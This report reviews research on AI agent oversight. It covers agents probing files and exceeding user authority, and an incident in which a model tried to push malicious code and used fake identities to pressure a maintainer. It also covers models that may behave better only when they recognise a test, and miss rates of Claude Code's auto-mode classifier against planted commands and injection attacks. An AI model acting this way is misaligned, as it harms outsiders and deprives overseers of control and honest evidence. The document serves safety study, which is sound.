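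### Two hundred agents, 18 tasks each

In November 2026, Jiang and Colditz modeled a study of AI agents on the Nurses' Health Study, which followed a large group of people and recorded what they did. Their 200 agents ran on nine models from five developers. Each agent worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks in the same order and kept a notebook about earlier tasks. It was told which files it needed and that the other files in the folder weren't part of the task, but it wasn't forbidden to open them.

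The researchers tracked whether agents opened an unneeded file in the task folder and whether they went beyond the assignment, which the researchers called probing. Probing included searching the rest of the computer, trying something the system blocked, and using private information found along the way.

| | Opened an unneeded file | Probed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 3,600 tasks | 23% | 18% |
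| Share of agents that did it at least once | 55% | 36% |
| Trend | From 32% in the first 6 tasks to 19% in the last 12 | 17–19% throughout |
| Change in odds with each further task (95% interval) | −12% (−15 to −10) | −2% (−5 to +1) |

The agents opened fewer unneeded files as they gained experience, but they kept probing at about the same rate. The drop in unneeded file access would therefore have been a poor reason for an operator to relax supervision.

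The study can't rule out that agents slowly probe less as they gain experience. Compounded over 17 further tasks, the interval runs from a 58 percent fall in the odds of probing to an 18 percent rise. Every agent also did the tasks in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of the tasks themselves. The later folders may have held less interesting files, for example. Shuffling the tasks for each agent would have separated the two effects.

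Experience didn't make the agents safer on average, but their records showed that they differed from one another. Of the 200 agents, 72 probed in about half of their tasks, while the other 128 never did. If every agent had had the same 18 percent chance of probing on each task, only about 6 would have finished without probing. An agent's behavior on early tasks therefore probably predicted its later behavior well, as long as the conditions stayed the same. Differences between models may explain much of this variation, but Jiang and Colditz chose not to rank the models.

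Jiang and Colditz assigned the tasks but only observed the agents' behaviour, so their most practical finding may not be causal. Once an agent had opened an unneeded file during a task, its odds of going on to probe were 1.96 times as high as those of an agent that had never opened one (95 percent interval 1.08 to 3.55). If opening these files leads to probing, keeping agents from opening them would prevent about a quarter of the probing (interval 5 to 38 percent). But some agents may just explore more than others, which would produce both behaviours. Researchers could test whether opening the files leads to probing by locking them for a random half of the agents.

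In a second experiment, 106 agents did 20 tasks each. They checked the data before analysing it in 83 percent of the first ten tasks but only 68 percent of the last ten. Their share of wrong or missing answers changed little, from 31 to 29 percent. Agents that had checked more often were less likely to get the next task wrong, so a useful habit was declining while the error rate stayed about the same.

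### Acting beyond the user's authority

Nobody had told those 200 agents to stay inside the task folder, so their probing was not necessarily a violation. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do things that their user hasn't authorised. For each task, the researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, wrote down the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions would exceed it. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. Posting a reply from the user's account exceeds the agent's authority, even if the post does no harm.

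Zhang and colleagues started with 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority and expanded them into 286 tasks. The test environment didn't block the forbidden actions, but agents could always complete the task without taking them. Agents could also ask a simulated user, who refused anything out of scope. The researchers ran every task with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). This made 24 configurations and 6,864 runs, and agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of the runs.

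| Comparison | Share of runs that exceeded authority |
|---|---|
| Lowest and highest of the 24 configurations | 10.5% and 26.6% |
| Lowest and highest average for a model | 15.4% and 23.7% |
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Overstepping would and wouldn't do direct harm (91 matched pairs of tasks) | 17.9% and 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions and ordinary pressures (87 matched pairs) | 17.6% and 23.5% |
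| Agent did and didn't consult the user before finishing | 14.0% and 21.6% |

The ordinary pressures included vague instructions and shortcuts around the approved route. Agents overstepped more often under these pressures than when an attacker had planted instructions for them, so a test suite with only attacks would miss much of the problem. More than a third of the violations came from tasks where overstepping did no direct harm, so an operator that logged only harm would miss many of them. Agents committed a violation in 19.1 percent of the runs in which they completed their task.

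Harnesses differed little on average, but the choice of harness mattered for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in about 14 percent of runs in two harnesses and 19 percent in the third. Moving an agent to a new harness can therefore make its old record less relevant, just as changing the model can.

Consulting the user looks like a simple safeguard, but its link to safer behavior may not be causal. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area, but the agents decided when to ask, so this is again confounding by indication. They may have asked mostly when the limits of their authority were easy to spot. The simulated user also replied every time, however often it was asked. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real users before anyone treats the link as causal.

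The 19.2 percent figure is also less precise than it would be if all 6,864 runs were independent, which would give a 95 percent interval of 18 to 20 percent. Each task has 24 runs, and if all 24 always ended the same way, the interval would be 15 to 24 percent. Even that may be too narrow, because 242 of the tasks are variations on the other 44.

### Success on one run and failure on the next

A single run of each task can't show whether an agent will handle it the same way next time. In Jiang and Colditz's second experiment, pairs of agents on the same model did the same task, and in 19 percent of pairs one agent got it right and the other got it wrong.

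Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, measured this inconsistency by running each task five times. They also reworded the instructions and made some of the agents' tools fail. The conference version of their paper covers 15 models released over 24 months (the first version, from February 2026, covered 14), tested on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the customer service tasks and almost none on the assistant tasks. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request.

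Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how the researchers define reliability. They wanted a measure that doesn't depend on how capable an agent is, so their score for consistent outcomes on a task is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails all five runs scores 1, the maximum. If a better model succeeds in three of the five, its score drops to 0.04, although most users would prefer it. The slow progress in reliability therefore doesn't mean that newer agents fail as often as older ones.

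Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an average could hide rare disasters. When they measured it separately, the newest models broke the customer service rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation, and a few violations were severe.

The inconsistency matters more than the trend when interpreting a clean record. An agent that handles a situation correctly 90 percent of the time has a 59 percent chance of doing so five times in a row. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary on the project's website, describes moderate reliability as acceptable when a person reviews the output, but a 90 percent success rate with unpredictable failures as unacceptable for unattended work.

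### Tests with real internet access

All of these tests limited the damage an agent could do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave seven models access to the real internet during difficult cybersecurity exercises. It had switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the models' full capabilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

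Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Claude Mythos 5, a rate of 21 percent (95 percent interval about 10 to 36 percent). One was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no such actions in a combined 44 runs, but by the rule of three, their average rate could still be as high as about 7 percent.

These runs were less controlled than a planned experiment. In some, a setup mistake made the task appear to have no permitted solution, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website that later agents found and used.

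In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. An operator that counted only harm would have recorded 122 incident-free runs.

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as part of the exercise, so one possible explanation was an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in October by replaying the incident with simulated tools and no internet connection:

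1. They stopped the original record just before the model submitted the malicious code and used compaction, the process that Summer Yue blamed for her deleted email, to reduce it to a summary.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

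After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Asking an agent what it considers acceptable is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does.

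An explicit prohibition had much more effect than information about the target. When the researchers also added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12 percent, with an interval of about 3 to 31 percent). Similarly, when Anthropic replayed one of its own incidents, in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company, adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. Clear written limits seem worth having, but a 12 percent attack rate is far too high for an operator to rely on them alone.

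### Agents that recognise tests

AISI's researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common this behaviour was. In each one, the agent had a cybersecurity exercise with a stated target and a history of failed attempts, and could attack an outsider instead.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
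| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same clean record for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, which is more reassuring. But Opus 5.5 and the other recent Claude models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing whether they would behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility unprompted in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues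 can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

Suppose a model oversteps in 30 percent of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 2 percent when it does. If it suspects a test half the time, evaluators will measure a rate of 16 percent. If its successor has the same two rates but suspects a test 95 percent of the time, they will measure 3.4 percent. The measured rate falls by almost four fifths, but both models would overstep equally often in real work that they didn't mistake for a test. Passing a test that the agent recognises is also no evidence that the agent isn't waiting for an opportunity to overstep.

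Recognition can also bias results upwards, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may take actions it would otherwise avoid. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent figure may be too high. Its attacks still went beyond its instructions. Mythos 5 had called a real person simulated, so an agent's claim to be in a simulation is a weak excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says nothing is real.

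Analysts can measure the effect of clues that a scenario is a test by changing them at random and keeping the rest of the scenario the same. The replay came close to this by adding randomly chosen pieces of information to the same summary. This method is better than trying to remove the bias by looking only at runs in which the model's output didn't mention a test, because the output doesn't include everything that affects the model's behaviour, and the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ from the others in how tempting they are.

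### From a test rate to a field rate

Two tests of the same model can give very different rates of severely harmful actions. In Anthropic's own simulated exercise, where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent or less in AISI's scenarios. Mythos 5 did so in about 80 percent of runs, compared with 60 percent in AISI's scenarios. Mythos 5 did far worse than the two newer models in both tests, but neither test's rates describe how a model behaves in general.

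Test designers also fill their tasks with hazards, because otherwise they would need very many runs to see any failures. In the authority study, every task offered the agent a way to overstep. Suppose only 1 in 500 of an operator's real tasks does so, and the agent still oversteps in 19.2 percent of those. It will then overstep about once in 2,600 tasks, and it has a 68 percent chance of completing 1,000 tasks without overstepping. An agent can therefore have a high failure rate in testing and a clean record in deployment. To estimate its own incident rate from the test result, the operator has to know how often its tasks present the hazard, which the experiment can't measure.

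Several other differences affect the conversion:

- **Safeguards.** Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents from its own tests.
- **Length.** The authority study limited each run to about five minutes and 35 turns, whereas Anthropic's incidents happened in runs with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Short tests can miss failures that build up slowly.
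- **Model version.** Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by the time AISI published its replay, so the 60 percent describes a model that many operators would no longer choose.

Tests also cover only the hazards someone thought to include. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how severely its models would misbehave in the incidents. The company had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one, but it expects other gaps remain and describes building tests that represent real deployment as an open research problem.

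## A case study of automatic approval in Claude Code

In August 2026 Anthropic gave its coding agent, Claude Code, more freedom by default and published its evidence for the decision. Until then, Claude Code normally asked the user before running most commands in a new session. Since 14 August, new sessions on several plans have started in auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions instead of the user.

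Anthropic argued that people had largely stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 percent of them, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97 percent. These figures alone don't show carelessness, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. Users did reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed, but people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

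By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Much of the work that auto mode was meant to take over from human reviewers was therefore not being reviewed.

### How auto mode decides

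Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the product's documentation, gives the order of decisions:

1. The user's own rules for allowing or blocking actions apply first, but auto mode sets aside the very broad "allow" rules.
2. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder usually need no check.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of most actions. This makes it harder for the agent, or for text planted in a web page, to talk it into approving something.
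4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

An unattended run has nobody to ask for approval. Since 4 December, such runs have ended with an error if auto mode couldn't check an action, according to oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.337* (2026).

The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the transcript each time. Compaction can therefore delete a limit, which Summer Yue believes happened to her instruction to wait. Anthropic recommends writing important limits as "deny" rules, which Claude Code enforces in every mode.

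### The rollout

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview for teams (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). In June, Anthropic (2026) made it available to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*, but users who had already chosen another default kept their setting. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would also default to auto mode on those plans. By December, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor started in auto mode on every plan, according to the newest version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

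The checks changed during the rollout. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* records that from 23 September, read-only shell commands also had to wait for review when the classifier ran on a server. The August evidence therefore applies to an earlier version of the checks. The later changes mostly look stricter, but nobody has published results from repeating the August tests on the new version.

### The planted commands

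The best evidence comes from an experiment with seeded hazards, which are harmless test events placed in ordinary work to see whether the agent or its safeguards respond correctly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands. The full breakdown follows from the counts that Anthropic published:

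| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Chance can't explain a gap this large. The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier blocked would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

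Testers blocked about 17 percent of the planted commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start. Placing the command at random would rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command appeared.

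It is harder to judge how well the 13.6 percent applies to real users. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk, and may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. They also didn't know the project, whereas a developer might recognise the name of the company's live database. On the other hand, people may pay more attention than usual when they know they are being evaluated, and real hazards are often less obvious than these commands. The experiment is strong evidence that people clicking through prompts miss blatant dangers, but only weak evidence about how well a developer would do when carefully checking a change to their own production system. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes production changes.

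A reviewer also has to let safe commands through, and a classifier that blocked everything would still catch 100 percent of dangerous ones. Anthropic didn't report false blocks for this experiment. In its earlier internal test, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, which is low enough to rule out indiscriminate blocking as the explanation for the 89 percent.

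### The flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional. Its safety software had flagged these sessions, and they came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

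Users chose the mode themselves, and some chose it according to risk. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published by Anthropic, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode to check each action by hand when working on production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, switches back to manual approval when the agent reviews colleagues' code. This confounding by indication could produce the whole difference between the modes. Suppose serious harm appears in 10 percent of flagged production sessions and 0.5 percent of other flagged sessions, whichever mode is on. If production work makes up 61 percent of flagged manual sessions and 20 percent of flagged auto sessions, the overall rates of serious harm will be 6.3 percent for manual and 2.4 percent for auto.

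The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. To get the rate of harm among all sessions, we would have to multiply the published percentages by the share of sessions flagged in each mode, which Anthropic didn't publish. The calculation below uses invented flag counts and assumes that the software flags every harmful session.

| Manual sessions flagged per 100,000 | Auto sessions flagged per 100,000 | Harmful manual sessions | Harmful auto sessions |
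|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 126 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 2,625 | 63 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 63 | 120 |

If the software flags auto sessions more readily, perhaps because it picks up on blocked actions, the extra harmless sessions lower the auto percentage and make auto mode look safer than it is. Flagging manual sessions more readily would instead make the comparison understate auto mode's advantage.

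Other biases could work in either direction. Auto sessions may be longer, since Vorwerck writes that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions. Longer sessions have more chances to go wrong, so counting harm per session could make auto mode look worse than it is. In the manual group, some harmful commands may have run under a broad "allow" rule without anyone seeing a prompt. Part of auto mode's advantage would then come from setting those rules aside, and a company that never allowed such rules would gain less by switching. Accounts that share their data may also do less sensitive work than those that refuse, so the result may not apply to the most cautious companies.

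The comparison is therefore weak evidence, compatible with auto mode preventing most serious harm, making no difference or making things worse. Anthropic could have resolved much of this uncertainty by making auto mode the default for a random half of eligible accounts in August and for the rest a few months later. Graders who didn't know which mode each session used could have looked for harm in a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not. If the true rates were 63 and 24 harmful sessions per 100,000, about 45,000 sessions in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the default changed the mode in only half of the sessions, the study would need about four times as many. Comparing the periods before and after 14 August would be less reliable, because Anthropic also released new models during the autumn.

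### The internal test and the red teams

Before it had the August data, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an employee's agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17 percent of them, but with so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

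These cases are more realistic than planted commands, but the sample has two weaknesses. It includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out cases that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same 52 cases to tune the classifier and choose what information to give it, so the 17 percent is probably somewhat optimistic. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is a big improvement for people who skip all checks but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action.

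Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, measured lower miss rates. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, added synthetic attacks to records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic never saw some of the attacks, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the examples.

Trajectory Labs, another outside company that Anthropic commissioned, tested 72 attacks that tried to hijack the agent through text it read. It ran each attack ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate of about 0.4 percent if the attempts were independent, but about 4 percent if the ten repeats of an attack always end the same way.

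The zero is also weak evidence that auto mode itself works, because Anthropic's latest models resist nearly all of the attacks without it. With permission checks turned off, the attacks succeeded against these models only 0.09 percent of the time on average. At that rate, 720 attempts on one model would have about a 52 percent chance of producing no successes even without auto mode.

Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem. Later in August, the researcher Rehberger reported success rates of 60 to 80 percent on very small samples (Crosley, 2026, *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*). A fixed set of attacks can't measure how well auto mode will do against an attacker who keeps looking for new ones.

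### Ambiguous requests

The worst results came from tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits of the agent's authority weren't. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test from April, found that auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that exceeded that authority (95 percent interval 74 to 87 percent). Some of these actions never reached the classifier, and it missed 70 percent of those it did evaluate.

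*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November run of the same 128 tasks on a newer version of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's auto mode missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, or 54 percent. It blocked the other 46 percent, but it also blocked 37 percent of the permitted actions, and chance could explain a difference that small. The equivalent checkers in Codex and Qwen Code missed 93 and 80 percent of out-of-scope actions, respectively. Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so these rates can't be used to rank the checkers.

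| Test of auto mode | Dangerous or out-of-scope actions missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks (internal) | 5.7% |
| Red-team attacks, after strengthening | 7% |
| Planted commands | 11% |
| Real cases of overstepping (internal) | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, November | 54% |
| Ambiguous requests, April | 81% |

The miss rates rise as the right answer depends less on the command and more on what the user meant. Sending passwords to a stranger is wrong in almost any project, but whether deleting a file is wrong depends on whose file the user had in mind. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so no checker could have determined those rules with certainty.

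The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which items the agent could change. On the same recorded actions, auto mode's miss rate fell from 67 to 8 percent, and its false blocks fell from 42 to 2 percent. The 67 percent comes from running the classifier again on the 24 actions it had first judged, and some of its decisions changed, so it is also inconsistent. When the agents redid all the tasks with the added sentence, none attempted an out-of-scope action. The researchers took these sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so real instructions will probably help less.

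Using a stronger model did not remove the need for clear limits. With Claude Opus 5.5 as its model, the classifier missed just 1 of the 24 actions, but only because the model refused to answer the detailed checks and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of tasks, the number of permitted actions wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

On ambiguous tasks, users who read the prompts might do much better than the classifier, because they know what they meant and the classifier can only infer it from the conversation. None of these studies tested this, which leaves a gap in the case for auto mode. The planted commands shown to the 1,053 testers were dangerous whatever the user wanted, so the testers never had to judge an unclear request.

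### What weak review means for a clean record

If human review catches very little, a clean record under review is better evidence about the agent than its operator may have assumed. Suppose reviewers stop a share *s* of the actions that would have caused an incident. If the agent, the tasks and the recording of incidents stay the same, a clean record of *n* reviewed tasks gives this bound for work without review:

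upper bound ≈ 3 / ((1 − s) × n)

For 10,000 reviewed tasks without an incident, the result depends heavily on *s*:

| Share of incidents that review prevents | Upper bound on the incident rate without review |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 3,200 |
| 13.6% | 1 in 2,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 89% | 1 in 370 |
| 99% | 1 in 33 |

An operator who believes its reviewers catch 99 percent of dangerous actions should learn almost nothing about the agent from an incident-free record. If the reviewers actually catch 13.6 percent, the agent has been working nearly unsupervised, and removing them would raise the expected number of incidents by only about 16 percent.

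But the reviewers also deserve little credit for the clean record. Either the agent rarely took hazardous actions or its tasks rarely gave it the chance, and the record doesn't show which. If the operator now gives the agent riskier work because a person will approve each step, that person will provide little protection. Reviewers who don't read prompts may also fail to notice damage afterwards, which would raise every upper bound in the table.

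A clean record under auto mode has the opposite problem, because the more incidents the classifier prevents, the weaker the record is as a reason to remove it. If the classifier stops 89 percent of the actions that would cause incidents, 10,000 clean tasks only rule out the possibility that the agent would cause incidents in more than about 1 in 370 tasks without the classifier.

Blocked actions would be better evidence about the agent, but only if someone checked what they were. Gusto found that about 10 percent of its sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". At the internal test's false-block rate of 0.4 percent, about 10 percent of 26-action sessions would include a block even if the agent never tried anything dangerous.

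## Evidence and rules for widening permissions step by step

An operator that wants to stop reviewing an agent's work eventually has to allow some unreviewed work and observe the results. Operators usually start with a small amount and expand it as long as nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out how large each step can be for a given level of risk.

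### Confidence bootstrapping

One method limits the chance of a mishap in the next period of operation. If that period goes well, the longer record justifies making the following one longer. The method doesn't try to show that a system's long-run accident rate is low, which could take hundreds of millions of miles for a driverless car.

The assessor starts with a confidence c that the system has no dangerous faults, or so few that they won't matter over the period in question. For the remaining 1 − c, the assessor assumes the worst. Let y be the chance that a faulty system would have passed the record so far. If the next period is k times as long as the record, then

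P(no mishap in the next period) = [c + (1 − c) × y^(k+1)] ÷ [c + (1 − c) × y]

and the assessor uses the value of y that makes this probability smallest.

Bishop and colleagues apply the method to test cars that each drive 10,000 kilometres a month. Simulations, laboratory tests and closed-track driving have made the developer 80 percent confident that the accident rate is at most 1 in 100 million kilometres. At that rate, the first 100 car-months carry a 1 percent chance of an accident, which the developer can ignore. If the developer accepts a 10 percent chance of an accident in the next period, that period can be three times as long as the accident-free record.

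| Month | Cars on the road | Car-months without a mishap | Further car-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet stays at nine cars, the last allowance covers another 4.3 months.

In the worst case, faulty cars would have had about a 61 percent chance of getting this far without a mishap. The clean record then lowers the probability that the cars are faulty from 20 to 13 percent. Faulty cars would have a 78 percent chance of a mishap over a period three times as long, so the chance that the cars are faulty and have a mishap in that period is about 10 percent (13 percent of 78 percent).

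The next table gives the starting confidence that an assessor needs for steps of different sizes.

| Length of next period, relative to the record | For 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 times | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 times | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

For very long steps, the assessor must start out almost as confident as they want to be at the end, so the record adds little. Short steps require much less initial confidence.

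Fast growth uses up the allowance sooner. When k is 5, one incident-free year with a fixed fleet supports five more years. If the fleet instead starts at zero and adds the same number of agents each month, one incident-free year supports only about 1.45 more. An operator that tests a permission with one team for months and then gives it to the whole company could use up its allowance within days.

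The calculation assumes that the system and its use stay the same, and a single mishap destroys the confidence built up so far. Bishop and colleagues therefore consider it suitable for simple machines in controlled places, such as a self-driving crane in a factory, and for the early operation of more complex systems.

### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety researcher, thinks this kind of reasoning puts the public at undue risk. In a December 2022 talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, Koopman criticised developers who use early mishap-free testing to argue that further testing is safe enough. The talk also criticised phased releases of software updates and "probably perfect" arguments, which rely on a belief that the system has no dangerous faults. Koopman wrote in a summary of the talk, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), that "Driver-out 'safety testing'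 is unsafe".

The test-car example shows why this objection is serious. The developer has no record before the first month, so the worst-case chance of a mishap is the full 20 percent, twice what it accepts later. Other road users share that risk without having agreed to it.

Bishop and colleagues partly answer Koopman's objection by requiring prior evidence, so a developer with none from before the road tests can't use their method. If the 80 percent confidence is justified, the chance of any mishap during the early test period stays at about 20 percent, however many steps the developer takes. But the method can't show that this confidence is justified. Koopman's objection is mainly about how much confidence good engineering should produce, which Bishop and colleagues call "a separate problem".

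Koopman proposes relying on a safety case rather than miles driven. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. For road tests with a human supervisor, Koopman and Osyk (2019) wanted the case to show that the supervisor is alert, handles failures adequately, and faces only the kinds of failure a person can handle. If supervisors keep reacting too late, the argument fails even if no one has crashed yet. *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) similarly bases the decision to deploy on a combination of testing, engineering rigour, feedback from operation and safety culture.

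The two approaches can work together, with a safety case justifying the starting confidence and the calculation then limiting the size of the next step. The safety case also gives an operator more reasons to stop. Suppose an agent's safety case includes the claim that staff can undo any database change within an hour. A few failed restore drills would undermine that claim and halt the expansion, even if no customer had lost any data.

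### Aviation's thresholds for twin-engine flights

Aviation regulators have for decades widened, in stages, how far twin-engine airliners may fly from an airport. US rules normally keep these planes within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at the speed they can fly on one engine. Airlines need approval for extended operations, or ETOPS, to fly farther. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, according to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007).

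The main measure is how often engines shut down in flight. The current thresholds come from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, which sets the design requirements. The last column gives the airline experience that the FAA's guidance required before 2007, although the FAA could accept less.

| Maximum time from an airport | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline experience |
|---|---|---|
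| 120 minutes | 0.05 or less, plus fixes expected to reach 0.02 | 12 months with the same aircraft and engines |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 or less | 12 months at 120 minutes |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 or less | Existing 180-minute approval (for 207 minutes) |

The shutdown rate is a 12-month average for all aircraft of that type worldwide, which together normally need at least 250,000 engine-hours in service. At the 180-minute threshold rate, that many hours would include about five shutdowns, enough for a rough estimate.

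The disaster the rule guards against, losing both engines, is much rarer than a single shutdown. Suppose each engine shuts down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours and the failures are independent. On a ten-hour flight, the chance that either engine stops is about 1 in 2,500, and the chance that the other then stops during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. Both would happen on about 1 in 42 million flights, and it would take about 125 million flights without a double failure to show directly that the rate is this low. The regulator avoids needing that many flights by counting single shutdowns, which are near misses.

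The calculation fails if one cause can stop both engines, such as a mechanic making the same mistake on each. The FAA therefore restricts work on both engines during the same maintenance visit. The US Code of Federal Regulations also requires an airline to look for common causes if its own rate exceeds 0.05 per 1,000 hours for approvals of up to 120 minutes, or 0.03 for approvals of over 120 and up to 180 minutes.

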